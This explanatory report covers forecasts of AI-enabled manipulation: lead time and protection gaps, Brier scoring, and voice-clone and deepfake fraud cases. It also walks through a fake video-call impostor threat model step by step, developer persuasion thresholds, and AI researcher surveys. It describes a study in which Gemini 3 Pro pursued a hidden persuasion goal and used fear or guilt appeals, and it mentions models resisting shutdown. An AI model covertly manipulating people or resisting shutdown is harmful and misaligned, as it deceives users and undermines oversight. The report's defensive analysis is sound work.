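# Forecasting the arrival of generative AI capabilities and the time left to prepare for manipulation

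## What lead time means and how forecasts are scored

Generative AI systems produce text, images, voices and video on request. Most people use them for ordinary work, but the same systems let a fraudster copy a relative's voice or a propagandist hold thousands of tailored conversations at once. In response, banks can add a second check on payments, platforms can label synthetic video, and legislatures can pass laws. These defences take months or years to put in place, so the people responsible for them need to know how long before a new manipulation tactic arrives they must start.

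Cryptographers already plan this way. Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use, so organisations have to replace it before large machines exist, and earlier still where data must stay secret for a long time. The planner starts from the expected arrival date and subtracts the time the replacement will take. For manipulation, both the arrival date and the preparation time are less certain, and the arrival date needs some care because a single tactic has more than one.

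### Four dates

Someone demonstrates a capability, ordinary people get access to it, someone misuses it, and eventually many people encounter it in daily life. Voice cloning, in which software learns to speak in a particular person's voice, shows that these events can be far apart and need not happen in that order.

In April 2017 the Montreal start-up Lyrebird presented a system that could copy a voice from one minute of recorded speech. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* quoted Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who heard a buzz and a faint robotic quality in the copies and thought convincing real-time copying was a few years off. Just under two years later, in March 2019, criminals imitated the chief executive of a German company by phone and persuaded the head of its British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters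 Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reported that several officials knew of no earlier crime that clearly drew on AI, though Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, cautioned that earlier cases might have gone unreported or unnoticed.

The date of public availability depends on how easy access must be to count. A fraud expert at the victim's insurer believed the 2019 callers had used commercial software, but easy access came much later. ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice tool to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) appeared eight days later, by which time the forum 4chan had filled with cloned celebrity voices reciting slurs.

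Exposure at scale is the hardest of the four to put a date on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of the internet crime complaints the bureau received that year and 4% of the losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the bureau had not reported such losses before. The figures cover every kind of fraud with an AI element, not just cloned voices, and exposure may have begun before this first count. A fair guess is that it began some time between early 2023 and 2025.

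Counting from Lyrebird's demonstration, the British executive had 23 months of warning, while the general public had between nearly six years and about eight. A claim that society had "years to prepare" for voice cloning, or "almost no time", can therefore be true of one group and false of another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It distinguishes between the lag separating two release dates, the time a given actor needs to find an adequate substitute, and the moment an attack or a protection is in use. A short lag between releases gives little information about when a fraudster will change tools or a bank will upgrade its checks.

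### Lead time, defence time and the protection gap

Lead time is the time between a credible warning of a tactic and exposure to it. Defence time is the time needed to design, adopt and spread a countermeasure. If work begins at the warning, people go without protection for however long the defence overruns the lead time:

protection gap = defence time − lead time (or zero, if the lead time is longer)

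If work begins some months after the warning, that delay adds to the defence time.

In an invented example, a forecast made in January 2025 puts a capability in January 2029, and the defence takes 30 months to prepare. A planner who starts as late as the forecast allows begins in July 2026. But the capability arrives in January 2027 and reaches the public at once. The defence is ready in January 2029, so people face the tactic without protection for 24 months, which equals the forecast's error. Had the planner started in January 2025, the defence would have been ready in July 2027 and the gap would have been 6 months, which is the 30 months of defence time less the 24 months of actual lead time.

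Because the planner started late, each month of forecast error left the public exposed for a month. A faster defence shortens that gap only if it takes less time than the length of the error. With a 12-month defence, the planned start would fall in January 2028, a year after the capability had arrived. A planner who noticed the arrival and started at once would leave a gap of 12 months. When a planner waits, the public is therefore unprotected for the length of the forecast error or the time the defence takes, whichever is shorter.

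An early start is not always justified, because early work costs money and a defence designed before anyone has seen the tactic may block the wrong thing. The case for starting early is strongest for defences that take a long time to build and are useful against many tactics, such as a second channel for confirming payments.

In the example, exposure also begins as soon as the capability exists. Usually there is some delay, and the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the window before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that most strategies for managing AI risk try to influence which systems developers build and how those systems spread. In the formula, such strategies increase lead time. They argue that controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows, so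 they propose societal adaptation, which focuses on the defence.

Other papers describe the same mismatch. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures that trail fast-changing capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses it as an inequality, in which the interval between consequential changes in AI is shorter than the time needed to assess and respond to them. It also warns that a slow response does not by itself prove that safeguards are inadequate, which is equally true of the protection gap. An existing rule may already cover the new behaviour, as when a law against fraud applies to a cloned voice without amendment. Developers may also hold a system back until controls are ready. The formula gives how long the new countermeasure is missing, but the harm done in that time depends on what other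 protections are in place.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Listeners can hear whether AI can clone a voice, but the date when AI becomes able to manipulate people depends on what counts as manipulation.

Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or actions with reasons or information they can examine. Manipulation does so through deception, pressure or the use of a person's weaknesses. A chatbot persuades when it compares the side effects of two sleeping pills, but manipulates if it invents a shortage to hurry the purchase. Manipulation is often covert, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises, so its targets do not fully realise how or why their judgement shifted. Researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Terminology also varies. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating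 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and call the honest kind "rational persuasion".

Much of the evidence about AI manipulation comes from tests of persuasion, partly for ethical reasons. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics board would let researchers inflict such harm on volunteers, so experiments measure milder effects.

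The other reason is that the measurements don't separate manipulation from good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side of a question about public policy, investment or health. Others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then recorded whether people had moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether they would act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. A move from 40 to 70 could come from a good argument, a scare or both, and the score would be the same. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", although they had set out to study manipulation.

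They also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. The model used at least one cue in 8.8% of its responses when it had only the hidden goal, and in 30.3% when its instructions told it to manipulate. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, but the version told to manipulate did not do significantly better than the other. An experiment like this is good evidence that talking with a model can change minds, but much weaker evidence of how far a fraudster would get with the same model when lies are permitted and real money is at stake. It could overestimate or underestimate the fraudster's success.

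### Probabilities, medians and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives the chance that a definite event will happen by a definite date. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that, before the end of 2027, a published test will find that most listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real one. Nobody could mark a vaguer prediction, such as "Deepfakes will become a serious problem", right or wrong. Resolution means settling a forecast question by a fixed rule once the outcome is known. The rule has to specify its source in advance, and sometimes no source exists. Before the FBI began to publish AI-related losses, for instance, there was no official figure to settle a question about the yearly total of such losses in the complaints it received.

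Forecasters usually answer questions about when something will happen with a median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having occurred. Planners easily misread this date. If January 2029 in the invented example was a median, the forecaster thought the capability was as likely to arrive before that date as after it, so an arrival in January 2027 does not show that the forecast was bad. A planner who counts back from the median accepts an even chance of finishing too late. An earlier date is more useful for defence, such as the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival.

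To judge forecasters one needs many resolved questions and a score. The usual choice comes from Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked on rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, of which only the first happens:

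(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.41

Divided by three, that is a score of about 0.14. (Brier's original version adds up the error for rain and the error for no rain, so its numbers are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

The Brier score squares the error to reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by using only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

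A score means little without a baseline. Answering one half to every question earns 0.25, and *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) uses that figure as its baseline. The base rate, the share of such events that usually happen, is harder to beat. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested language models on prediction-market questions and found that four of them scored between 0.183 and 0.192, well below 0.25 but only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a predictor that used only the base rate. Scores also varied more between topics than between those four models. Two forecasters who answered different questions are therefore hard to rank, and a good score on questions about benchmarks may not carry over to questions about fraud.

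The Brier score has another limitation for anyone planning a defence, because it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. A forecaster who gives 20% to something that happens gets the same penalty as one who gives 80% to something that does not, but only the underestimate leaves people unprotected. Two panels with the same score can therefore differ considerably in usefulness if one tends to predict that capabilities will arrive later than they do.

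### Errors about capability, use and effect

A forecast can be about what a system can do, what people will do with it, or what will change as a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical demonstration, deployment and wider social change, which may happen on different timelines.

Baumann's 2017 remark was about a capability, convincing imitation in real time. The 2019 fraud does not clearly refute it. The Wall Street Journal reported that nobody had established whether software answered the victim's questions live, and the callers only had to convince one man, over the phone, with an hour to pay. But anyone who had taken "a few years" as the time left before misuse would have been wrong, because the criminals may not have needed the capability Baumann described. A forecaster can also make the opposite error, correctly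 predicting the year in which fake video becomes convincing but wrongly expecting it to change how people vote. A defender who plans on the capability date alone starts too late to stop the fraud and may build an unnecessary defence against the video.

Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the problem.

| Evidence | On the accuracy of forecasts | On lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models (accounts of who might attack whom, and how) | Little, until someone compares them with later cases | Which step a defence could block, and so what work to start |
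| Surveys of AI researchers | How expectations compare with events once the dates pass | How far ahead specialists saw a capability coming |
| Scored forecasting panels | Measured error, mainly about capabilities | Whether forecasts tend to run early or late |
| Election predictions | Errors about use and effect | How long warnings came before the first cases |
| Persuasion experiments | Whether a predicted ability exists yet | A latest possible date for its arrival |
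| Records of spread and misuse | Outcomes to check forecasts against | Dates of availability, misuse and exposure |
| Tests of users | Whether a predicted deception works on people | How much protection people have without a new defence |
| Timetables of laws and standards | Whether official deadlines held | Defence time |

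## Threat models of AI-enabled manipulation

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack whom, by what steps, and where defenders could intervene. Bernardi and colleagues define it simply as a model of one possible causal pathway to harm. Security specialists write threat models for attacks that nobody has carried out yet, so they are a good place to look for early warnings of new manipulation tactics.

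To build a threat model of AI-enabled manipulation, an analyst chooses an attacker with a particular aim, and a target who could satisfy that aim. The analyst then lists the abilities the attack requires and writes out the attack as a sequence of steps. The attacker has to complete every step, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

### A fake colleague on a video call

Suppose a criminal group wants money from a company. It picks an employee who can approve payments and decides to imitate the finance director, whose conference talks are online. A member of the group will join a video call as the director and ask for an urgent transfer.

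In *On the Horizon* (2022), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz called this an "interactive deepfake" and described its parts. A camera follows the impostor's head, mouth and expression, software transfers the movements to a rendering of the director's face, and another program converts the voice. Most of these parts already existed. In 2016 the research system Face2Face tracked one person's face and animated another's in real time on an ordinary PC. By 2020 another system could turn speech into a matching, photo-realistic face in 5 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Horvitz expected such parts to be combined in toolkits "soon".

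He also considered how far the impostor could be automated. In a large meeting, people mostly greet each other, nod, laugh when others laugh and say goodbye, all of which software can copy. A simple dialogue program could respond to a trigger such as a call for a vote, while a human stood by to take over if the conversation became difficult. Automation would let a gang hold more calls at once than it has human impostors.

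| Step | What the attacker needs | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to deceive and whom to imitate | Names, roles and reporting lines | Publish fewer staff details |
| Build the likeness | Video and speech samples | Little, if the person speaks in public |
| Enter the meeting | An invitation or a plausible pretext | Ask for a second proof of identity at the door |
| Hold the conversation | Live face and voice software, some knowledge of the company | Set a test that only the real colleague could pass |
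| Obtain the payment | An employee who can pay alone | Call back on a known number, or require a second approver |
| Move the money | Accounts to receive it | Delay or recall the transfer |

Horvitz proposed the identity check and the live test, which he called an "authenticity challenge". Bernardi and colleagues suggest hiding staff details to defend against phishing. The payment controls are standard practice against all kinds of fraud.

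AI has made the most difference to the likeness, which is also the step the defender can do least about. The later steps hardly depend on how good the fake is. Calling back on a known number works against a crude fake, a perfect one or a human mimic, so a company could have introduced this check in 2018 without knowing when live video fakes would become convincing. A threat model is most useful to defenders because it can identify work worth starting without a forecast date. The exercise gives no estimate of when the first such fake call will take place or how many will follow.

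### Predictions from 2018 to 2023

An early and broad set of threat models came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would ease a trade-off that had limited attackers. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to someone using details of that person's life, works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labour. If software did the research and writing, fraudsters could send tailored messages in bulk, even in languages they did not speak.

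They expected criminals to use synthetic speech for impersonation. They also described chatbots that win people's trust through long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In politics, they foresaw fake videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts, and bots that would swamp real information with noise.

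Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was "plausible in the next 5 years", which takes the horizon to early 2023. They added that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", since some might prove technically impossible in that time and others might be possible but never attempted. The closest thing to a dated prediction in their report is a 2017 poll at Black Hat, a security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That was well before the March 2019 fraud that used the German chief executive's voice, so the majority probably expected attacks too early, unless earlier ones went unnoticed.

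Horvitz also predicted "compositional" deepfakes, in which a propagandist places several fakes, some of them backdated, among real events so that together they support a false account of what happened. He pointed to a precursor that needed no AI. In November 2021 someone planted a false story about American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine in an obscure corner of YouTube. On the day Russia invaded, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited it as an established finding. Horvitz thought software might "one day" plan such operations by itself, choosing which fakes to insert and revising the story as the public reacted. He gave no dates more specific than "soon" and "one day".

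After a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown University described how language models would likely change written propaganda in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023). They grouped the changes by the actors who run covert campaigns, their behaviour and the content they spread. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Campaigns would grow, and operators might use chatbots to hold one-to-one conversations. Messages would read more naturally to foreign audiences. They would also be harder to trace, because investigators often catch campaigns by spotting the same text pasted under many names, and models could word each message differently.

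They also worked out when a propagandist would save money by using a model. Say a writer earns *w* an hour and writes *H* posts in that time, so that each post costs *w*/*H*. A reviewer on the same wage checks *R* machine-written posts an hour, of which a share *p* is usable. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, each usable post then costs *w*/(*pR*), and the model is cheaper when

*R*/*H* > 1/*p*

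If one in five of the model's posts is usable, using the model saves labor when a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues thought some campaigns could probably meet this condition already.

Looking ahead, they compared the state of the technology in 2022 with ways it might change. Models strayed from their tasks and made things up, but better training could make them follow instructions. They could write short articles but not sustain much dialogue, though larger models, or models trained on measures of influence such as clicks, might do more. A few companies and universities did most of the leading work, and no free tool produced state-of-the-art text at scale. That could change if a government invested in AI for influence, the marketing industry adopted it, or someone put a leading model online with an easy-to-use interface.

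Goldstein and colleagues said that these projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts", and they listed five critical unknowns:

- which abilities useful for influence would emerge as a by-product of ordinary research
- whether models built for propaganda would work better than general ones
- how much various actors would invest
- whether governments or industries would develop norms against such use
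- when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had answered the last question by the time the paper appeared in January 2023. Something similar had happened to Brundage and colleagues, who noted that face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread on Reddit while they were writing. Both groups took at least a year to get from workshop to publication, and that delay reduced the time their warnings gave people to prepare.

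### What practitioners reported

By 2024, some specialists were dealing with AI-made fraud and propaganda at work. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 of them in five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. "Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for protecting users from harmful content and behaviour. Child-safety experts met in Dublin, scam experts in Singapore and experts on violent extremism in London, while San Francisco hosted separate workshops on elections and harassment.

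Each workshop lasted six hours. Participants wrote down memorable experiences with generative AI, heard a short lesson on how it works, and described changes they expected in their field within one or two years. They then discussed how attackers might use AI and wrote an optimistic story, set two years in the future, in which AI had reduced harm.

Experts in all five fields said attackers could now do more, faster and with less skill. A romance scammer who used to message a few victims could now use a dashboard to oversee chatbots messaging many. A scam expert described using a single prompt to request the same disinformation in ten languages. Extremism specialists had seen cloned celebrity voices reading propaganda and AI-made anime that drew unusually large audiences, and they said recruitment chatbots already existed. A harassment expert had seen people dismiss real recordings of themselves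 as deepfakes.

The experts wanted to use the same technology to sort harmful content before a human has to look at it, trace the accounts and payments behind a scam, and write replies to propaganda. They also imagined assistants that would guide victims through the reporting systems of several platforms. Most of these uses were still hopes. The experts expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and defenders to catch up later, but they did not say how long this protection gap would last.

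They expected the gap to be more serious in some areas than in others. Child-safety teams rely heavily on matching images against a list of known abuse material, which does not include newly generated images. Scam teams already used AI against well-equipped criminals and thought the balance between the two sides might not change. Election specialists already faced so much misleading material that they expected AI to have a fairly modest effect. These teams start from such different levels of protection that a single date for "AI manipulation" would be of little use to any of them.

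Kelley and colleagues caution that they heard from one group per field in four cities, that the workshop design may have influenced the answers, and that expert opinion in this area changes quickly. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, which also hosted the sessions. The paper appeared in the proceedings of an April 2026 conference, 15 months after the last workshop and just over two years after the first. It is good evidence that certain tactics were in use by early 2025, but weak evidence of how common they were. One child-safety expert said that reports sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" a year. That figure is an impression from one workplace and does not separate AI-made material from the rest.

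### Which tactics appeared

| Predicted tactic | Timing given | Seen since? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice used to impersonate someone | Within about five years (Brundage and colleagues) | Yes, in March 2019 |
| Fake video of a national leader | Within about five years (Brundage and colleagues) | Yes. In 2022 a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender |
| Impostor on a video call | "Eventually" (Brundage and colleagues); "soon" (Horvitz) | Yes, in the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, though how much of the call was live is uncertain |
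| Propaganda tailored to its audience in many languages | None (Goldstein and colleagues) | Yes, according to the workshop experts |
| Chatbots that persuade people one to one | None (Goldstein and colleagues) | In part. The workshop experts knew of extremist recruitment bots |
| Bots that swamp real information | Within about five years (Brundage and colleagues) | In part. Volume has grown, but a deliberate attempt to drown out the truth is hard to identify |
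| Coordinated fakes that build a false history | None (Horvitz) | Not among the workshop experts' examples |
| Software that plans such a history by itself | "One day" (Horvitz) | Not among the workshop experts' examples |

Brundage and colleagues did an impressive job of naming tactics in their 2018 report. A bank that read it that year would have known about both cloned voices and fake video calls before criminals used either against a company.

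The same bank would have had little idea which fraud to prepare for first. The voice fraud came 13 months after the report and the Arup fraud almost six years after it. "Within five years" was too late for the first and too early for the second, and it is unclear whether "eventually" meant within those five years. Since nobody assigned probabilities to these tactics, no one can compute a Brier score for them, and analysts face no penalty for listing tactics that never appear. Long lists will contain many hits even if their authors have no special skill at judging what is likely.

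The larger omission is how often the threats occur. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claims about how likely or important their example threats are. Someone choosing between a second approver for payments and a detector for synthetic histories needs that information.

### Where to place a defence

Threat models are more helpful for deciding which defences to build. Goldstein and colleagues divided a propaganda campaign into four stages: someone has to build a capable model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the text has to reach people, and people have to believe it. Developers could make models stick closer to facts, train them on marked data that makes their output easier to recognise, or restrict who uses them. Platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a person, or adopt provenance data, which are signed records of where a piece of media came from. Schools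 and other institutions could teach people to judge sources. Goldstein and colleagues endorsed none of these measures in particular, and warned that some would need technical breakthroughs and others would be socially unacceptable.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a sequence in which an AI system is developed and diffuses, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. They concentrate on the stages after diffusion because intervening earlier offers less protection once capable models have spread. Society can make the harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop the use from causing the initial harm (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy).

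In their election example, someone makes synthetic media to mislead voters. The initial harm is that voters hold false beliefs about the election, and the impact may be lost votes, an unrepresentative result or political instability. To prevent this use of AI, a country could criminalise election interference or have social networks verify that users are human. To defend voters, it could run awareness campaigns, adopt provenance data or deploy tools that detect AI content. If voters are deceived anyway, the remedies are a transparent investigation and, in an extreme case, a new election.

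Most discussion of deepfakes concerns detection and labels, which are defences in this sense. Remedies deserve more attention from anyone worried about lead time, because they depend less on knowing the tactic in advance. For example, a court that can examine a disputed election quickly is useful whether the deception used a cloned voice, a chatbot or a forged leaflet. Remedies can also reduce, though not always reverse, the harm done during a protection gap, before the avoidance and defence measures that could prevent it are ready.

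Brundage and colleagues thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. Their report gives no figures, but the election example makes this plausible, because a software company can send a patch to every machine, while an awareness campaign has to persuade voters one at a time.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI developers have also used threat models to decide when a new system needs extra safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add them. In principle, the developer doesn't need to know in advance when a model will reach that level, because it can test each model and act when the ability appears.

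OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical" so that it could notice a growing threat early and adapt its safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework*. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm and has three tracked categories.

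Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk and might now regard it as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for this change, a rule that the framework covers harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". He saw some sense in the rule, since harms that people can deal with after they start require less preparation. But he argued that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun, and that a company has to track risks long before they become problems.

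Mowshowitz's objection is strong for political manipulation but weaker for fraud. When criminals adopt a new trick, banks and police can respond while most people are still unharmed. If a model were good enough to change what voters and officials believe, it might also have influenced the people who would have to order a response. No evidence described so far shows that models are near that level. That is a reason to set a high threshold, which OpenAI could have done while continuing to measure.

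Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. This also matters for manipulation, because Goldstein and colleagues had named fine-tuning as a cheap way for propagandists to get a model suited to their work.

Google DeepMind went the other way in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) described its approach as evidence-based and meant to stay ahead of emerging risks. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. That definition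 doesn't include a number for how large a change must be to count as substantial. The company's own experiment with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that choosing a number would be hard, because a shift in opinion in that experiment could come from a good argument or a scare. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It now describes the risk as misuse of highly manipulative models that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. The company sets a threshold by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It tests models for those abilities before their first public release. It also uses a somewhat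 lower "alert threshold" to signal that a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment, and says it may test more often if rapid progress makes this margin too small.

The same version introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant risks that fall short of severe. Weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment each have a tracked level, but manipulation does not. Google DeepMind may add more as its threat modelling develops. For now, its early warning covers only manipulation on a very large scale, so the frauds and influence campaigns that practitioners already see could grow considerably without triggering it.

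The two companies had much the same threat models available but reached opposite decisions within half a year. The models could not have shown which decision was right, because they describe how manipulation might cause great harm but include no estimate of how likely that is.

Even a well-placed threshold applies to only one company's models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risky model is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and poorly protected, it counts the added risk of its own release as low. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it means the protection weakens once a less careful developer has released the same ability.

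## Surveys of AI researchers

People who write threat models name manipulation tactics but seldom estimate when they will arrive. Surveys of AI researchers give dates, but for general abilities such as writing an essay rather than for particular frauds. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led four rounds of the best-known survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The respondents, who have recently published at leading AI conferences, know the technology well, but most have no particular training in forecasting.

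The 2023 round was the largest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offering each $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people their e-mails reached. They compared samples of those who responded and those who didn't, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average. Companies build most of the leading systems, so the survey may have missed some of the people who see new abilities first.

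The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. Each respondent judged four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The survey told them to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible months before any system performs it, or years before if nobody tries. Widespread misuse would come later still, because someone must first build and release the system. If a feasibility forecast is accurate, defenders who prepare by that date will be ready before widespread misuse is possible.

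The definition also makes some errors much easier to prove than others. A working system shows that the task was feasible by that day at the latest, so it can show that a forecast date was too late. If no such system appears by the forecast year, the forecast may still have been right. For example, the 2016 respondents collectively gave even odds that AI could beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that no system had yet done so, but that no large company had put much effort into it.

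### From three answers to one date

For each task, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone might see a 10% chance within 3 years, a 50% chance within 8 and a 90% chance within 20. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points, using the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. The curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) gives the probability that respondent *i* would assign to the task being feasible by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *N* respondents:

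*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

The forecast date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%. If one person gives AI an 80% chance of being able to do a task by 2030 and another gives it 10%, the average is 45%, which is far from both estimates.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much these choices matter. The gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it often cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such distortions have little effect on the group result, but the method of averaging matters more. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean lowers the probabilities for the early years, because a minority who expect rapid progress pull up the mean but not the median.

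Adamczewski has very little confidence that either the mean or the median is the better way to combine the researchers' forecasts. For defence, the mean seems safer because it gives more weight to the minority who expect early arrival. Their forecasts matter when a planner wants the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, and if they are right, a planner who relied on the median will have missed the warning.

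### Essays, speech, songs and novels

None of the 39 tasks is to persuade or deceive anyone. The closest are tasks that would help someone do so, such as imitating a voice actor or handling a bank's telephone calls as well as its human staff. The 2023 respondents collectively gave every task in the table below at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, by late 2033. An exact year is available for a few tasks, either from the 2023 survey or from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the original report on the 2016 round by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues.

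| Task | Even odds by | What has happened | Does that settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 (2016 survey) | GPT-4 earned the top grade in a US history exam in March 2023 | Nearly. The task was probably feasible at least three years early |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | Late 2033 at the latest (2023 survey) | The public has had convincing voice tools since January 2023 | No. It takes a test with expert listeners |
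| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2028 (2023 survey) | A song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd spread online in April 2023 | No. A person wrote and sang it before software changed the voice |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 (2016 survey); late 2033 at the latest (2023 survey) | Sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing | No. There is no agreed test of "good enough" |

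The essay result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The exam was the Advanced Placement test for American high-school students, which includes timed essays, so it is close but not identical to the survey's task.

It is unclear whether three of the four forecasts were right, mainly because of how AI Impacts worded the tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that the essay and speech tasks might already be feasible, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models on them. Laboratories have little reason to hire expert listeners just to settle a survey question. For defenders, the lack of testing hardly matters for speech, because a fake voice on the phone has to convince a frightened relative, not an expert. The criminals who imitated a German chief executive in 2019 needed much less than the survey task required.

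### The date for a bestseller

For a survey in late 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, as well as a new group of researchers. The new group gave a 50% chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2034. The date from the 2016 survey was 2059, so the forecast had moved 25 years earlier in little more than three years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which had greatly improved how computers handled text.

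The 2016 question was about feasibility, whereas in 2019 the novel had to reach the list and the achievement had to be public. The harder task should have pushed the date later, which makes the shift to an earlier date more notable.

The figure is still uncertain because it compares two different groups of people, and the 2019 survey collected an average of only about 37 forecasts per milestone. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the forecasts for the bestseller. Half the respondents in each survey gave probabilities for set periods, which were 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. The shorter periods may have led people to think of earlier dates.

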